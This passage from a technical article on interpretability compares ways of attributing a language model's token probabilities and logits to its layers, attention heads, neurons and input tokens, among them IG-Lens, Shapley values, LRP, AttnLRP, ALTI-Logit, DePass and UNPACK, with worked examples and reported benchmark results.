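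where $a_{l,t}$ is the layer's DLA score. This is the gradient score for a probability, averaged over the path instead of taken at the final state. In the saturation example, this averaging raises each layer's score from 0.035 to 0.241, so the two scores add up to the actual rise.

With two tokens and a frozen divisor, the probability depends only on the sum of the layers' contributions to the logit difference, so Integrated Gradients divides the change in probability in proportion to those contributions. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) calls this property proportionality. With more tokens, the bracketed term in the formula changes along the path, so the shares no longer follow from a single logit difference.

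The Shapley value averages a layer's marginal contribution over every order in which one could add the writes. If $x_S$ is the embedding plus the writes of the layers in a set $S$, the score is

$$A_l = \sum_{S \not\ni l} \frac{|S|!\,(L-|S|-1)!}{L!}\,\bigl[f(x_S + w_l) - f(x_S)\bigr].$$

The fraction is the share of layer orderings in which exactly the layers in $S$ come before layer $l$. Baseline Shapley is Sundararajan and Najmi's name for the version of the Shapley value in which an absent feature takes its baseline value. Here the features are whole writes, and the baseline is the zero vector.

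An exact calculation needs the readout of every subset of layers, which means 65,536 subsets for a 16-layer model and about 4.3 billion for a 32-layer one. The method in *Efficient Shapley Value-based Non-Uniform Pruning of Large Language Models* (2025) involves the same number of subsets but must also rerun the model for each one, whereas fixed writes require only the readout. An analyst can also sample random orders, which takes one readout per layer for each order. Integrated Gradients takes less computation for deep models, since Sundararajan and colleagues recommend 20 to 300 gradient evaluations.

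Integrated Gradients and Baseline Shapley both correspond to older cost-sharing rules and share several formal properties. According to *Unified Shapley Framework to Explain Prediction Drift* (2021), Integrated Gradients satisfies proportionality, while Baseline Shapley instead satisfies demand monotonicity. Demand monotonicity means that if raising a feature never lowers the output, raising it never lowers that feature's score.

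An example from Sundararajan and colleagues shows how much attributions can depend on the path. The function is $\min(x_1, x_2)$, which increases by 1 between the baseline $(0,0)$ and the input $(1,3)$. On the straight path, $x_1$ is always the smaller number, so Integrated Gradients attributes the whole increase to it. The Shapley value gives each feature one half, because it averages over both orders of changing the features, and in each order the minimum rises only when the second feature is changed. A telescoping method that changes $x_1$ and then $x_2$ attributes the whole increase to $x_2$. Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference for Integrated Gradients or Shapley here "somewhat subjective".

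### IG-Lens

In June 2026, Nguyen applied the telescoping route to token probabilities in a method called IG-Lens. The analyst chooses layers $L_1 < \dots < L_k$, always including the final one. The path starts at a baseline vector $h_{\text{base}}$ and visits the residual stream after each chosen layer, $h_{L_1}, \dots, h_{L_k}$, in straight segments. Each segment's score goes to the layer where it ends. If $h_{L_0}$ stands for the baseline and $\Delta_j = h_{L_j} - h_{L_{j-1}}$, the score is

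$$\mathrm{IG}_{L_j} = \int_0^1 \nabla f(h_{L_{j-1}} + \alpha\Delta_j)\cdot \Delta_j\, d\alpha = f(h_{L_j}) - f(h_{L_{j-1}}).$$

The second equality is the gradient theorem for one segment. Nguyen then proves completeness by summing over the segments. Every intermediate probability appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the sum is the final probability minus the baseline probability.

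A program can approximate the integral by evaluating the gradient at $m$ points, with an error that shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/m$. Nguyen's default estimator instead divides the segment into $m$ steps and adds up the observed changes in probability:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{IG}}_{L_j} = \sum_{i=1}^{m}\left[f(h^{(i)}) - f(h^{(i-1)})\right].$$

The idea comes from *IDGI* (Yang, Wang and Bilgic, 2023), which aims to produce less noisy maps of the pixels that matter to an image classifier. At each step, IDGI measures the change $d$ in the output and gives feature $i$ the share $g_i^2 d / \sum_k g_k^2$, where $g$ is the gradient. The shares sum to $d$, so the method is complete with any number of steps, but it isn't linear because the squared gradient of a sum is not the sum of the squared gradients. IG-Lens needs only a total for each segment, so it doesn't use these shares. Its layer scores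 are linear in the function being explained, since each is a difference between two values of that function.

The calculation is fast because the readout treats every vector separately. For $T$ tokens and $k$ segments, the program stacks all $Tk(m+1)$ points into one table, applies the readout to every row and subtracts neighbouring results. It computes no gradients. Memory is the main constraint because each row produces a logit for every token in a vocabulary of about 128,000, so the program processes the table in chunks. This method would fail if $f$ included the remaining layers, because their attention blocks would mix the positions.

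### Default scores and the logit lens

The intermediate values in the default estimator cancel for any number of steps, so each score is the logit-lens probability at one chosen layer minus that at the previous chosen layer. For the first chosen layer, the baseline's probability is subtracted instead.

Nguyen reports that 4 steps and 64 steps give the same total up to rounding, and offers this as evidence that the default has no approximation error. The totals agree because the points inside a segment do not affect the result. For eight tokens and five segments with four steps each, the batched program evaluates 200 points, although 48 readouts would be enough, six per token for the baseline and the five chosen layers.

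The integral therefore adds no information to the layer totals. Nguyen argues that the default also filters out steps where the gradient is large but the probability doesn't change. This filtering corrects an error in the approximate sum of gradients that the exact integral doesn't have. Integration would be useful for dividing a segment's score further, for example between a layer's attention and MLP blocks, because that requires a rule for crediting simultaneous changes.

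The default estimator has a practical advantage when the baseline is the zero vector, an option in Nguyen's code. Between zero and $h_{L_1}$, the stream changes only in length, which RMSNorm removes. Almost all of the change in probability therefore occurs very close to zero, where the small constant in the divisor is not negligible. A sum of gradients at ordinary intervals would miss this change and give the first layer a score near zero, while the default estimator gets the correct total by subtracting the probabilities at the end points.

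Nguyen describes IG-Lens as the first exact additive decomposition of probability across layers, to the author's knowledge, and acknowledges that the telescoping step is elementary. Yu and Ananiadou's earlier log-probability scores for whole blocks telescope in the same way, but leave out the final normalisation. IG-Lens contributes a clear accounting of plain probabilities that includes the normalisation.

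The method also has the logit lens's weaknesses, so a layer that merely converts an answer into a form the readout can decode gets the credit for that answer.

### The capital of Vietnam

Nguyen demonstrates the method on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a 16-layer model that answers "What is the capital of Vietnam?" with "The capital of Vietnam is Hanoi." The chosen layers are 12 to 16. The published table omits the scores for layer 16 to save space, but subtracting the other scores from the total recovers them:

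| Token | Layer 12 | Layer 13 | Layer 14 | Layer 15 | Layer 16 | Total | Onset layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.000 | 0.002 | 0.011 | 0.710 | 0.213 | 0.936 | 15 |
| capital | 0.959 | 0.033 | −0.081 | 0.080 | 0.009 | 1.000 | 12 |
| of | 0.973 | −0.003 | 0.026 | 0.004 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 12 |
| Vietnam | 0.504 | 0.041 | 0.144 | 0.192 | 0.119 | 1.000 | 12 |
| is | 0.029 | 0.753 | 0.188 | 0.025 | 0.005 | 1.000 | 13 |
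| H | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.003 | 0.704 | 0.277 | 0.984 | 15 |
| anoi | 0.025 | 0.015 | 0.180 | 0.190 | 0.590 | 1.000 | 16 |
| . | 0.001 | 0.047 | 0.372 | 0.577 | 0.001 | 0.998 | 15 |

Each row covers a separate prediction, made after the model had produced the tokens above it. The onset layer is the earliest chosen layer at which the running sum of the scores' absolute values reaches half its total.

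The two pieces of "Hanoi" become readable late, gaining most of their probability in layers 15 and 16. For "capital", layer 14 has a score of −0.081, a drop that layer 15 almost exactly reverses. The logit lens would show the same drop as a fall from about 0.99 to 0.91.

The scores for layer 12 cover the whole segment from the baseline to layer 12, so they combine the effects of the embedding and the first twelve layers. An onset of 12 for "capital", "of" and "Vietnam" therefore only means layer 12 or earlier. "Vietnam" also only narrowly meets the threshold. If the rule required 55 percent instead of half, its onset would move to layer 14.

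### The choice of baseline and layers

Under telescoping, leaving out a layer transfers its score to the next chosen layer. In the two-layer example, choosing only layer 2 would give it the entire rise of 0.461. Adding a layer splits one existing score in two and leaves the rest unchanged. Scores from different sets of layers are therefore comparable only if they cover the same stretch of the network. Nguyen's code defaults to six evenly spaced layers, so in a deep model one score may cover many layers. Choosing every layer removes this ambiguity and adds little computation, since each added layer requires only one more readout.

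Changing the baseline changes only the score of the first chosen layer. If the worked example started from an average stream of $(3,1)$ instead of the embedding, the baseline would already give A a probability of 0.857. Layer 1's score would then fall from 0.417 to 0.060, while layer 2's would stay at 0.044. IG-Lens uses an average of this kind by default. The choice of baseline hardly mattered in the run on the capital of Vietnam, because the baseline probabilities in the example output are about 0.0001.

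With Integrated Gradients or the Shapley value, a new baseline can change every layer's score. All the marginal changes then start from different states.

### The proposed ablation test

An exact sum doesn't establish that an onset layer is important to the computation. Nguyen proposes to test this by disabling layers or replacing their states and checking whether the probability falls most at the onset layer. Nguyen doesn't run the test in the paper, the code's documentation contains no results from it, and no later study appears to have run it by December 2026.

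Nguyen also proposes checking whether IG-Lens onsets track the difficulty of a prediction better than the layer at which the logit lens crosses a threshold. Both are calculated from the same logit-lens readings, so a comparison with onsets based on logits or interventions would be more informative.

A layer with a large score may matter little in the ablation test, and one with a small score may matter a lot, because IG-Lens ignores what a layer contributes through later layers. Shapley values computed by rerunning the model include these contributions and still sum to the change in probability, but they require much more computation. Nguyen nevertheless presents the omission as unavoidable, saying that scores can't both measure total effects and sum to the change in probability. DLA also leaves out contributions through later layers, although Nguyen recommends it for readers who want total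 effects.

### Layer conductance

Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, took a different approach, which lets the whole network respond. They move the network's input in a straight line from a baseline $x'$ to the actual input $x$ and run the network at points along the way. The conductance of a hidden neuron $y$ is the part of the output's change that passes through it:

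$$\mathrm{Cond}^y = \sum_i (x_i - x_i') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial y}\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha .$$

By the chain rule, summing the products of derivatives over all neurons in one layer gives the derivative of the output with respect to the input. The conductances in that layer therefore sum to $F(x) - F(x')$.

The same argument applies to every other layer, so adding up the layers counts the same total once per layer. If a two-layer model gave A a probability of 0.500 on a baseline input and 0.961 on the actual input, the conductances after layer 1 would sum to 0.461, and so would those after layer 2. Conductance can therefore be used to compare neurons within a layer, but its layer totals can't be used to tell which layer contributed more.

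In a transformer, this form of completeness holds only if every path from the input to the output passes through the chosen neurons. The residual stream after a layer, taken at all token positions, meets this condition. A single position isn't enough, because later attention blocks also read the others. An MLP block isn't enough either, because the residual stream carries information around it.

Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, showed that conductance is itself a path method. Moving the derivatives with respect to the input inside the integral and applying the chain rule gives

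$$\mathrm{Cond}^y = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial y}\,\frac{dy}{d\alpha}\, d\alpha .$$

The path is the curve that the hidden activations follow as the input changes, so a program can multiply each neuron's gradient by the observed change in its activation between neighbouring points. This avoids the slow calculation that had limited one of Dhamdhere and colleagues' tests to 100 images. The curve is also a practical example of a path that may turn back, because an activation can rise and then fall.

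In that test, Dhamdhere and colleagues disabled filters (groups of neurons that detect the same pattern) in an image classifier and measured the fall in the score of the predicted label. Conductance had a correlation of 0.79 with the fall. Multiplying the gradient by the activation gave a higher correlation, 0.92, although its scores are not complete. The researchers had expected this, because disabling one filter at a time resembles taking a gradient.

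In a classifier of handwritten digits, Shrikumar and colleagues reset the 10 percent of neurons that differed most from the baseline to their baseline values, then compared the change in the output with the sum of those neurons' scores. In the second layer, the average error was 255.5 for conductance and 255.3 for the gradient multiplied by the neuron's change. DeepLIFT, which is also complete and is faster, had an error of 145.7. Completeness guarantees the right total when all the neurons return to baseline together, but these results show that it need not make the scores more accurate for a subset.

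### Three answers for the two-layer example

The table shows how each route divides the 0.461 rise in A's probability between the two layers, with the divisor either frozen at 5 or recalculated along the path.

| Route | Layer 1, frozen | Layer 2, frozen | Layer 1, live | Layer 2, live |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer order (telescoping) | 0.417 | 0.044 | 0.417 | 0.044 |
| All writes together (Integrated Gradients) | 0.346 | 0.115 | 0.26 | 0.20 |
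| Average over both orders (Shapley value) | 0.344 | 0.117 | 0.198 | 0.263 |

Every pair of scores sums to 0.461, apart from rounding, but the split between the layers varies. Telescoping gives layer 1 about 90 percent of the rise, and Integrated Gradients with a frozen divisor gives it 75 percent. The Shapley value with a live divisor gives it 43 percent, so layer 2 ranks first.

Telescoping gives the same result in both cases because the divisor happens to be 5 before and after layer 2's write, and the embedding favours neither token. Layer 1 receives most of the attribution because of saturation.

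With a frozen divisor, the Shapley value almost matches the proportional split of Integrated Gradients. Layer 1 contributes 0.417 when its write is added first and 0.271 when it is added second, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.344.

The live divisor makes a larger difference. Adding layer 2's write first produces the short stream $(1,-1)$, the same state that remains when layer 1's write is removed, with a probability of 0.982 for A. Layer 1's write then lowers that probability, so layer 1 scores −0.021 in this order:

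| Order | Layer 1 | Layer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, then layer 2 | 0.417 | 0.044 |
| Layer 2, then layer 1 | −0.021 | 0.482 |
| Average | 0.198 | 0.263 |

Integrated Gradients with a live divisor falls in between. Halfway along its path, the stream is $(4,0)$, and making the first entry larger no longer changes the normalised vector. After that point, B's entry is negative, and more of layer 1's write moves its normalised value closer to zero. Layer 1 therefore gains about 0.265 in the first half of the path and loses about 0.005 in the second.

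Layer 2's higher Shapley value depends on the state $(1,-1)$, which the model never produced on this prompt. Sundararajan and colleagues warn that such combinations may be unlike anything the network saw in training and could distort the scores. Telescoping avoids them when the baseline is the embedding, so it is better for finding when a prediction became readable. But its scores depend on the order of the layers as well as the writes, so they can't show that layer 1's write was intrinsically more useful.

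Disagreements like this also occur in practice. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six input-feature attribution methods on four tasks, where the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They argue that asking which method is correct is usually the wrong question, and that a study should report its reference point and path along with its scores. A study of layer attributions should also report how it treats the divisor, since in this example that choice determines whether the Shapley value ranks layer 1 or layer 2 first.

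## Carrying contributions through attention and MLP blocks

DLA gives a layer full credit for its output, even if the layer only responded to an earlier layer's output. Several methods pass this credit back to the earlier outputs while keeping scores that sum to the logit. They make each block linear in its input by treating a few numbers inside it as constants, as DLA does with the final divisor.

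### Making a block linear

An attention head is already close to linear, because its output is a weighted sum of vectors from the current and earlier positions. Suppose the attention weights $\alpha_{ij}$ and the divisors $s_j$ of the normalisation keep their values from the actual forward pass. With RMSNorm, the output at position $i$ is then

$$\text{head}_i = \sum_{j\le i} \frac{\alpha_{ij}}{s_j}\,(g \odot x_j)\,W_{OV}.$$

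The stream $x_j$ is the sum of the embedding and all earlier writes at position $j$, so the head's output splits into one term for each of them.

An MLP neuron needs one more constant. Its input $z$ is the dot product of its weights with the normalised stream, which also splits into one term per earlier write. Its output $\phi(z)$ does not split, because $\phi$ is nonlinear. But for any nonzero $z$,

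$$\phi(z) = \frac{\phi(z)}{z}\, z ,$$

and the analyst can hold the ratio $\phi(z)/z$, known as the gate, at its actual value. For ReLU, the gate is 1 if the neuron is active and 0 if it is not. Each earlier write then receives its part of $z$ multiplied by the gate.

Suppose layer 2 in the two-layer example consists of one ReLU neuron that reads the first coordinate of the normalised stream. Its input is $7/5 = 1.4$, of which the embedding supplied 0.2 and layer 1 supplied 1.2. Layer 2's DLA score of 0.8 on the logit difference is divided in the same proportion, with one seventh going to the embedding and six sevenths to layer 1.

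| Contributor | DLA score | After passing back layer 2's credit |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 0 | 0.114 |
| Layer 1 | 2.4 | 3.086 |
| Layer 2 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Sum | 3.2 | 3.2 |

Layer 1's new score includes what it contributed through layer 2, so reporting 3.086 for layer 1 and 0.8 for layer 2 would count 0.686 twice. Scores that include contributions through later layers therefore sum to the logit only when the analyst counts them at a single stage of the network, as with conductance. Most of the methods below count them at the input, which gives a score for each token of the prompt. The credit that passes through a layer can still show how important that layer is, but the scores for different layers overlap.

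### ALTI-Logit

*Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues, 2023) starts from the DLA score of each attention block. It treats the attention weights and each LayerNorm's standard deviation as constants, so the score splits over the positions the block's heads read from. These position scores are not yet scores for input words, because the state at each position mixes information from several tokens.

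ALTI-Logit estimates how the layers mix information from different positions. For each position in a layer, it estimates what share of the state came from each position in the layer below, with the shares summing to one. Multiplying these tables of shares layer by layer gives the share of each input token. For example, suppose that two positions in some layer contribute 10 and 4 logits to the next word. If the token "upon" makes up half of the state at the first position and a quarter at the second, it receives $10 \times \tfrac12 + 4 \times \tfrac14 = 6$ logits.

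ALTI-Logit stops tracing at MLP blocks. Each MLP block's output at the last position keeps its whole score, so apart from biases, the logit equals the sum of the token scores plus one score per MLP block. ALTI-Logit therefore leaves DLA's layer totals unchanged and also breaks down the attention scores by input token.

ALTI-Logit uses the same token shares for every logit, so they are a coarse description. If half of a position's state comes from one token and half from another, and a head copies only the part from one of them, ALTI-Logit still credits both tokens equally.

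Ferrando and colleagues tested whether the shares help by comparing ALTI-Logit with a simpler version that assumes each position still holds only its own token. They used grammatical tasks in which a known word determines the right answer, and measured the mean reciprocal rank. This is 1 if the known word always scores highest, and a word in second place counts as one half. On sentences such as "The grandfathers of Diana drink", where another noun separates the subject from its verb, using the shares raised the result for GPT-2 Small from 0.802 to 0.949. But when the decisive word came directly before the prediction, as in "these children", the result fell from 0.737 to 0.646. Tracking the mixing seems to help mainly when the relevant word is some distance away.

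### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts at the output and works backward. Researchers introduced it in 2015 to find the pixels that matter to an image classifier's prediction. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) adapts it to transformers and explains its central idea, that the total contribution stays constant from layer to layer. The paper scores only attention heads, so it stops propagation at the layer that contains them instead of continuing to the input.

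Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, set out the rules for a complete transformer. At a linear step with outputs $z_j = \sum_i x_i w_{ij} + b_j$, input $i$ receives the relevance

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{x_i w_{ij}}{z_j}\, R_j ,$$

where $R_j$ is the relevance of output $j$. Each input thus receives credit in proportion to what it supplied. In practice, a program also adds a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. An activation function passes its relevance back unchanged. The standard deviation in a normalisation layer counts as a constant, and so do the attention weights, so all of a head's relevance goes to the vectors it moved.

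For example, if two components contribute $+3$ and $-1$ to a ReLU neuron, its input and output are both 2. When the relevance arriving at the neuron equals its output, the linear rule gives the components $\tfrac32 \times 2 = 3$ and $-\tfrac12 \times 2 = -1$, as a frozen gate would. With the smoother activation function SiLU, the output would be 1.76, and the components would receive 2.64 and $-0.88$.

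The same rule misses some kinds of influence. If the components sent $+1$ and $-3$ instead, the ReLU neuron would stay off and both components would get zero attribution, even though the $-3$ keeps it off.

Arras and colleagues prove that LRP gives the same scores as gradient times input in a modified copy of the model where the frozen quantities are constants during differentiation. One ordinary backward pass is therefore enough to compute the scores.

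LRP assigns some of the credit to biases instead of inputs. If the neuron also had a bias of 1, its input and output would be 3. The two components would still receive 3 and $-1$, and the remaining 1 would belong to the bias. The scores of the input tokens therefore sum to the logit only in a model without biases. Arras and colleagues suggest setting all biases to zero to test an implementation, since any remaining gap between the summed scores and the logit must then come from something else. An analyst can also list the biases' share as a separate contribution, so that the total equals the logit again.

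### AttnLRP and the attention softmax

Attribution with frozen attention weights doesn't explain why a head attended to one position and not another. AttnLRP, which Achtibat and colleagues introduced in 2024, also attributes relevance to the computation of those weights. Where an attention weight multiplies a value, AttnLRP gives half of the relevance to each. It then propagates the weight's half back through the softmax to the queries and keys.

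As Arras and colleagues show, AttnLRP's rule for the softmax is again the gradient multiplied by the input. If $a_i$ is the attention score of position $i$ before the softmax, $\alpha_i$ is the resulting weight and $R_i$ is the relevance of that weight, the score receives

$$a_i\left(R_i - \alpha_i \sum_k R_k\right).$$

This rule does not pass on all the relevance it receives. Suppose two positions have scores of 1 and 0, which the softmax turns into weights of 0.731 and 0.269, and the larger weight receives a relevance of 1. The rule assigns $1 \times (1 - 0.731) = 0.269$ to the score of 1 and nothing to the score of 0, so the remaining 0.731 is lost. The softmax produces positive weights even when all its inputs are zero, so part of its output does not come from any input. Arras and colleagues compare this part to a bias.

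AttnLRP thus accounts for a kind of influence that LRP and ALTI-Logit leave out, but it loses exact completeness. Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends partly on whether the method assigns the additional attribution correctly.

### A test on subject-verb agreement

Arras and colleagues compared the methods on about 28,500 sentences from Wikipedia. Each sentence has at least one noun of the opposite number between its subject and verb, as in "the keys to the cabinet are". They used each method to explain the difference between the logits of the right and wrong verb forms, keeping only sentences that the model completed correctly. They checked whether the scores pointed to the subject, which a grammar parser had identified. The table gives the mean reciprocal rank.

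| Method | GPT-2 Small | GPT-2 XL | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-3B | BERT-base | BERT-large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALTI-Logit | 0.808 | 0.852 | 0.623 | 0.557 | – | – |
| LRP | 0.706 | 0.754 | 0.533 | 0.622 | 0.637 | 0.521 |
| AttnLRP | 0.634 | 0.658 | 0.814 | 0.764 | 0.705 | 0.580 |
| Size of gradient | 0.551 | 0.546 | 0.366 | 0.311 | 0.718 | 0.551 |
| Gradient times input | 0.353 | 0.408 | 0.407 | 0.413 | 0.316 | 0.249 |
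| Random scores | 0.360 | 0.360 | 0.326 | 0.326 | 0.149 | 0.149 |

ALTI-Logit has no results for BERT because the method would need a substantial redesign for models that normalise after each block.

AttnLRP did best on the Llama models and ALTI-Logit on GPT-2. They also led on a second measure, how often the subject was among the two highest-scoring tokens, with about 88 percent for AttnLRP on both Llama models and 87 to 89 percent for ALTI-Logit on GPT-2. The order changed slightly when methods were ranked by the share of positive credit that fell on the subject, with LRP beating ALTI-Logit on GPT-2 Small by 0.367 to 0.342. Every method was close to chance or below it on a fourth measure, whether the sign of a score alone separated the subject from other words, so a positive score by itself is weak evidence that a token mattered.

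Arras and colleagues could not explain why the ranking depends on the model family. In a few Llama-3.2-1B examples they plotted, ALTI-Logit gave a high score to the special token that opens the text as well as to the subject, which may account for some of its weaker results there. A method's success on GPT-2 is therefore not a good reason to expect it to work on Llama.

The benchmark assumes that a model which chooses the right verb form does so because of the subject. That is plausible for these sentences, but a model could also use other cues. The result also depends heavily on the choice of reference word. According to Arras and colleagues, the original evaluation of ALTI-Logit on a similar dataset used the first subject in the sentence as the reference, even when it belonged to a different verb. With the right subjects, the result for GPT-2 Small was 0.81 instead of about 0.60.

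### DePass

*DePass* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) carries contributions forward instead of backward. It splits the state at each position into several vectors that sum to it, for example one per input token, and sends each vector through the remaining layers separately. Each normalisation layer divides every vector by the full state's divisor, and each attention head applies its actual weights to every vector. The vectors still sum to the model's true state after each block. At the end, each vector's score for a token is its dot product with that token's unembedding vector.

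Because DePass tracks whole vectors, the same run that explains logits can also show which tokens contributed to any direction in the residual stream, such as one that a separate classifier uses to detect false statements.

DePass differs most from LRP in its treatment of MLP neurons. If component $m$ sends $a_m$ into a neuron, it receives the following share of the neuron's output:

$$\frac{e^{a_m}}{\sum_{m'} e^{a_{m'}}}.$$

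In the one-neuron example, this softmax rule gives the components 1.964 and 0.036, while a frozen gate gives 3 and $-1$. The table also shows two variations with the same total input of 2.

| Sent into the neuron | Credit with a frozen gate | Credit with the softmax rule |
|---|---|---|
| +3, −1 | 3, −1 | 1.964, 0.036 |
| +1.5, +1.5, −1 | 1.5, 1.5, −1 | 0.961, 0.961, 0.079 |
| +3, 0, −1 | 3, 0, −1 | 1.873, 0.093, 0.034 |

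Both rules are complete, since the credits in every row sum to 2. But the softmax rule does not assign credit in proportion to the contributions. Splitting the larger component into two equal halves reduces its total credit from 1.964 to 1.921, although the neuron receives the same input. A component that contributes nothing still receives a credit of 0.093. The component that lowered the neuron's output receives a small positive score, so the rule cannot show that two components had opposite effects on a neuron.

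The effect of splitting also appears in real prompts. In Hong and colleagues' example "Catalonia belongs to the continent of", the model's vocabulary splits "Catalonia" into two tokens. The tokens scored 6.16 and 1.27, or 7.43 together, but the whole word scored 6.38 when the researchers treated it as one component from the start. In another prompt, the three tokens of the surname "Darrieux" scored 6.05 together, while the whole word scored 4.12. The other words' scores moved in the opposite direction, so the totals stayed the same apart from rounding.

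Splitting raised the joint scores of "Catalonia" and "Darrieux" but lowered that of "Danielle", the first name in the "Darrieux" prompt. The two tokens of "Danielle" scored 1.30 together, while the whole word scored 1.85. Splitting also lowered the joint score in the one-neuron example. The softmax rule can produce both increases and decreases. Components that send almost nothing into a neuron receive nearly equal shares, so two small pieces get about twice as much as one. This may explain the increases, since most words probably send little into most neurons.

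### Tests of DePass

Despite these properties, the softmax rule did better than a proportional rule in a test with Llama-2-7B on factual prompts such as "Audible.com is owned by". When Hong and colleagues removed the 10 percent of tokens with the highest scores, the probability of the right answer changed by an average of 80.8 percent with the softmax rule and 59.4 percent with the proportional rule. When they kept only the top-scoring half of the tokens, where a smaller change is better, the probability changed by 81.6 percent with the softmax rule and 92.3 percent with the proportional rule. The softmax rule may do better because it prevents large positive and negative credits from building up over many layers. However, the test depends only on how the tokens rank by score, not on the sizes of the scores.

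A second experiment used DePass to remove misinformation. Hong and colleagues put a false statement before a question and trained a classifier to recognise untruthful content from the model's internal states. An earlier method, TACS, removes the tokens whose own states look untruthful. DePass traces those states back to the tokens that contributed to them and removes the same number of tokens as TACS. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. In CounterFact, the model completes a fact, and in TruthfulQA, it chooses between two answers.

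| Model and dataset | Question alone | With false statement | After TACS | After DePass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, CounterFact | 57.5 | 10.2 | 25.7 | 43.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, CounterFact | 60.6 | 3.3 | 16.0 | 59.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, CounterFact | 72.2 | 9.5 | 33.3 | 55.6 |
| Qwen2-7B, CounterFact | 39.4 | 6.5 | 23.9 | 29.7 |
| Qwen2-7B, TruthfulQA | 77.2 | 47.3 | 68.4 | 64.9 |

DePass beat TACS in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset that Hong and colleagues tried. Both exceptions were Qwen2 models on TruthfulQA. The gains on CounterFact are large enough to suggest that tracing a state back to its sources provides information that inspecting each token's own state does not.

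DePass is also much faster than disabling components one at a time. Scoring all 11,008 neurons of one MLP block in Llama-2-7B took 7.2 seconds, compared with 321 seconds for ablation. But DePass has to carry a separate vector for every component, so memory limits how many it can handle at once. Hong and colleagues also acknowledge that, because DePass freezes the attention weights, it traces what the heads move but doesn't explain why they attend where they do.

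### Credit through queries and keys

Freezing attention weights leaves out important effects on some tasks. To complete "Alice and Bob went to the store. Bob gave a drink to", GPT-2 Small uses heads that detect the repeated name. Their output changes the queries of later heads, which then copy "Alice" rather than "Bob". The repetition of "Bob" therefore affects the answer mainly by changing attention weights.

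UNPACK, the method of *Every Component Is a Lookup*, traces contributions backward through the model. At each attention head, it can divide the credit equally among the queries, keys and values, then pass each share to the earlier writes to the residual stream that produced that input. On 100 name-completion prompts, the best variant gave the right name the highest score of any token 97 percent of the time, compared with 21 percent for the corresponding variant that traced only the keys.

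UNPACK also gave the two occurrences of the repeated name different scores. For the logit of "Bob" relative to that of "Alice", the first "Bob" received an average score of 22.2 and the second only 7.3. In control prompts without a repeated name, the name at the second position scored 23.9 for its own logit. This fits the earlier finding that the second occurrence triggers suppression of the name.

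An attention score can be close to zero because large positive and negative contributions cancel, even when the weight after the softmax is substantial. Dividing the score's credit in proportion to the contributions then means dividing by a number close to zero, which produces enormous positive and negative credits. UNPACK prevents this by keeping the denominator at or above 0.8 times the sum of the contributions' absolute values.

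The floor discards some credit. For contributions of $+3$ and $-1$, the absolute values sum to 4, so the denominator is 3.2 instead of 2. A credit of 2 is then split into 1.875 and $-0.625$, which sum to only 1.25. But the method was unreliable without the floor. In a check on ten prompts, the right name outscored the first occurrence of the other name in 70 percent of cases with no floor, and in all cases with a factor of 0.2 or more. UNPACK also leaves out biases. The paper tests token attribution only on name completion, where researchers already knew which heads mattered, so it is unclear how well UNPACK works on less familiar tasks.

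Layer-wise Target Propagation, the backward method of Jantsch and colleagues, avoids tracking every component forward through the network. When frozen values make the network linear, sending a component forward and taking its dot product with the unembedding vector gives the same number as sending the unembedding vector backward and taking its dot product with the component. One backward pass therefore provides a target vector at every point in the network, and a component's score is its dot product with the local target. DePass cannot use this method because its softmax shares depend on how the analyst divides the state.

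Layer-wise Target Propagation also traces credit through the parts of each block that control how much content passes through. In many current models, an MLP neuron multiplies a gate value by a content value, and the method passes half of the credit through each. In attention, it passes half through the values and a quarter each through the queries and keys. These proportions are a choice, and the best split in tests on factual prompts depended on what was being ranked. The method ranked input tokens best when 50 to 70 percent of the credit went through the content routes (the content values in MLPs and the values in attention), but it ranked heads and neurons best at about 20 percent.

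Jantsch and colleagues use AttnLRP's rule for the attention softmax, so their scores also lose some of the credit. They estimate that each layer absorbs about 2.3 percent of the credit and describe this as a small proportion. At the input, however, the average normalised gap between the sum of the scores and the target logit was 0.73. If that gap is a fraction of the logit, almost three quarters of the logit was lost, about as much as 32 layers would absorb at 2.3 percent of the original logit each. The corresponding gap for gradient times input was 1.01.

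Scores that leak can still rank tokens well. Jantsch and colleagues tested several methods on Llama-3.1-8B by zeroing the embeddings of either the high-scoring tokens or all the others. The table shows how much more of the right answer's probability remained when they kept the high-scoring tokens than when they zeroed them, averaged over different numbers of tokens. Higher values are better.

| Method | Factual prompts | Questions about a passage | Film reviews |
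|---|---|---|---|
| Layer-wise Target Propagation | 28.1 | 74.8 | 30.2 |
| DePass | 16.3 | 59.2 | −15.8 |
| Integrated Gradients | 14.6 | 61.6 | 11.1 |
| Average attention weight | 19.2 | 72.4 | 11.5 |
| Random scores | 8.6 | 1.8 | 1.5 |

Layer-wise Target Propagation had the best results on all three datasets, and on the questions about a passage it took 129 seconds, compared with 5,452 for DePass. The plain average of the attention weights also beat DePass on all three, although its scores are not parts of the logit. Completeness is evidently neither necessary nor sufficient for doing well on this kind of test.

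### Attribution graphs

Anthropic's circuit tracing (2025) changes the units that receive credit. As *Every Component Is a Lookup* describes it, the method trains an additional network, a cross-layer transcoder, whose features replace the model's neurons as the basic units. Only a few features are active on any prompt, which makes them easier to interpret. An attribution graph shows how the active features contribute to one another and to the output.

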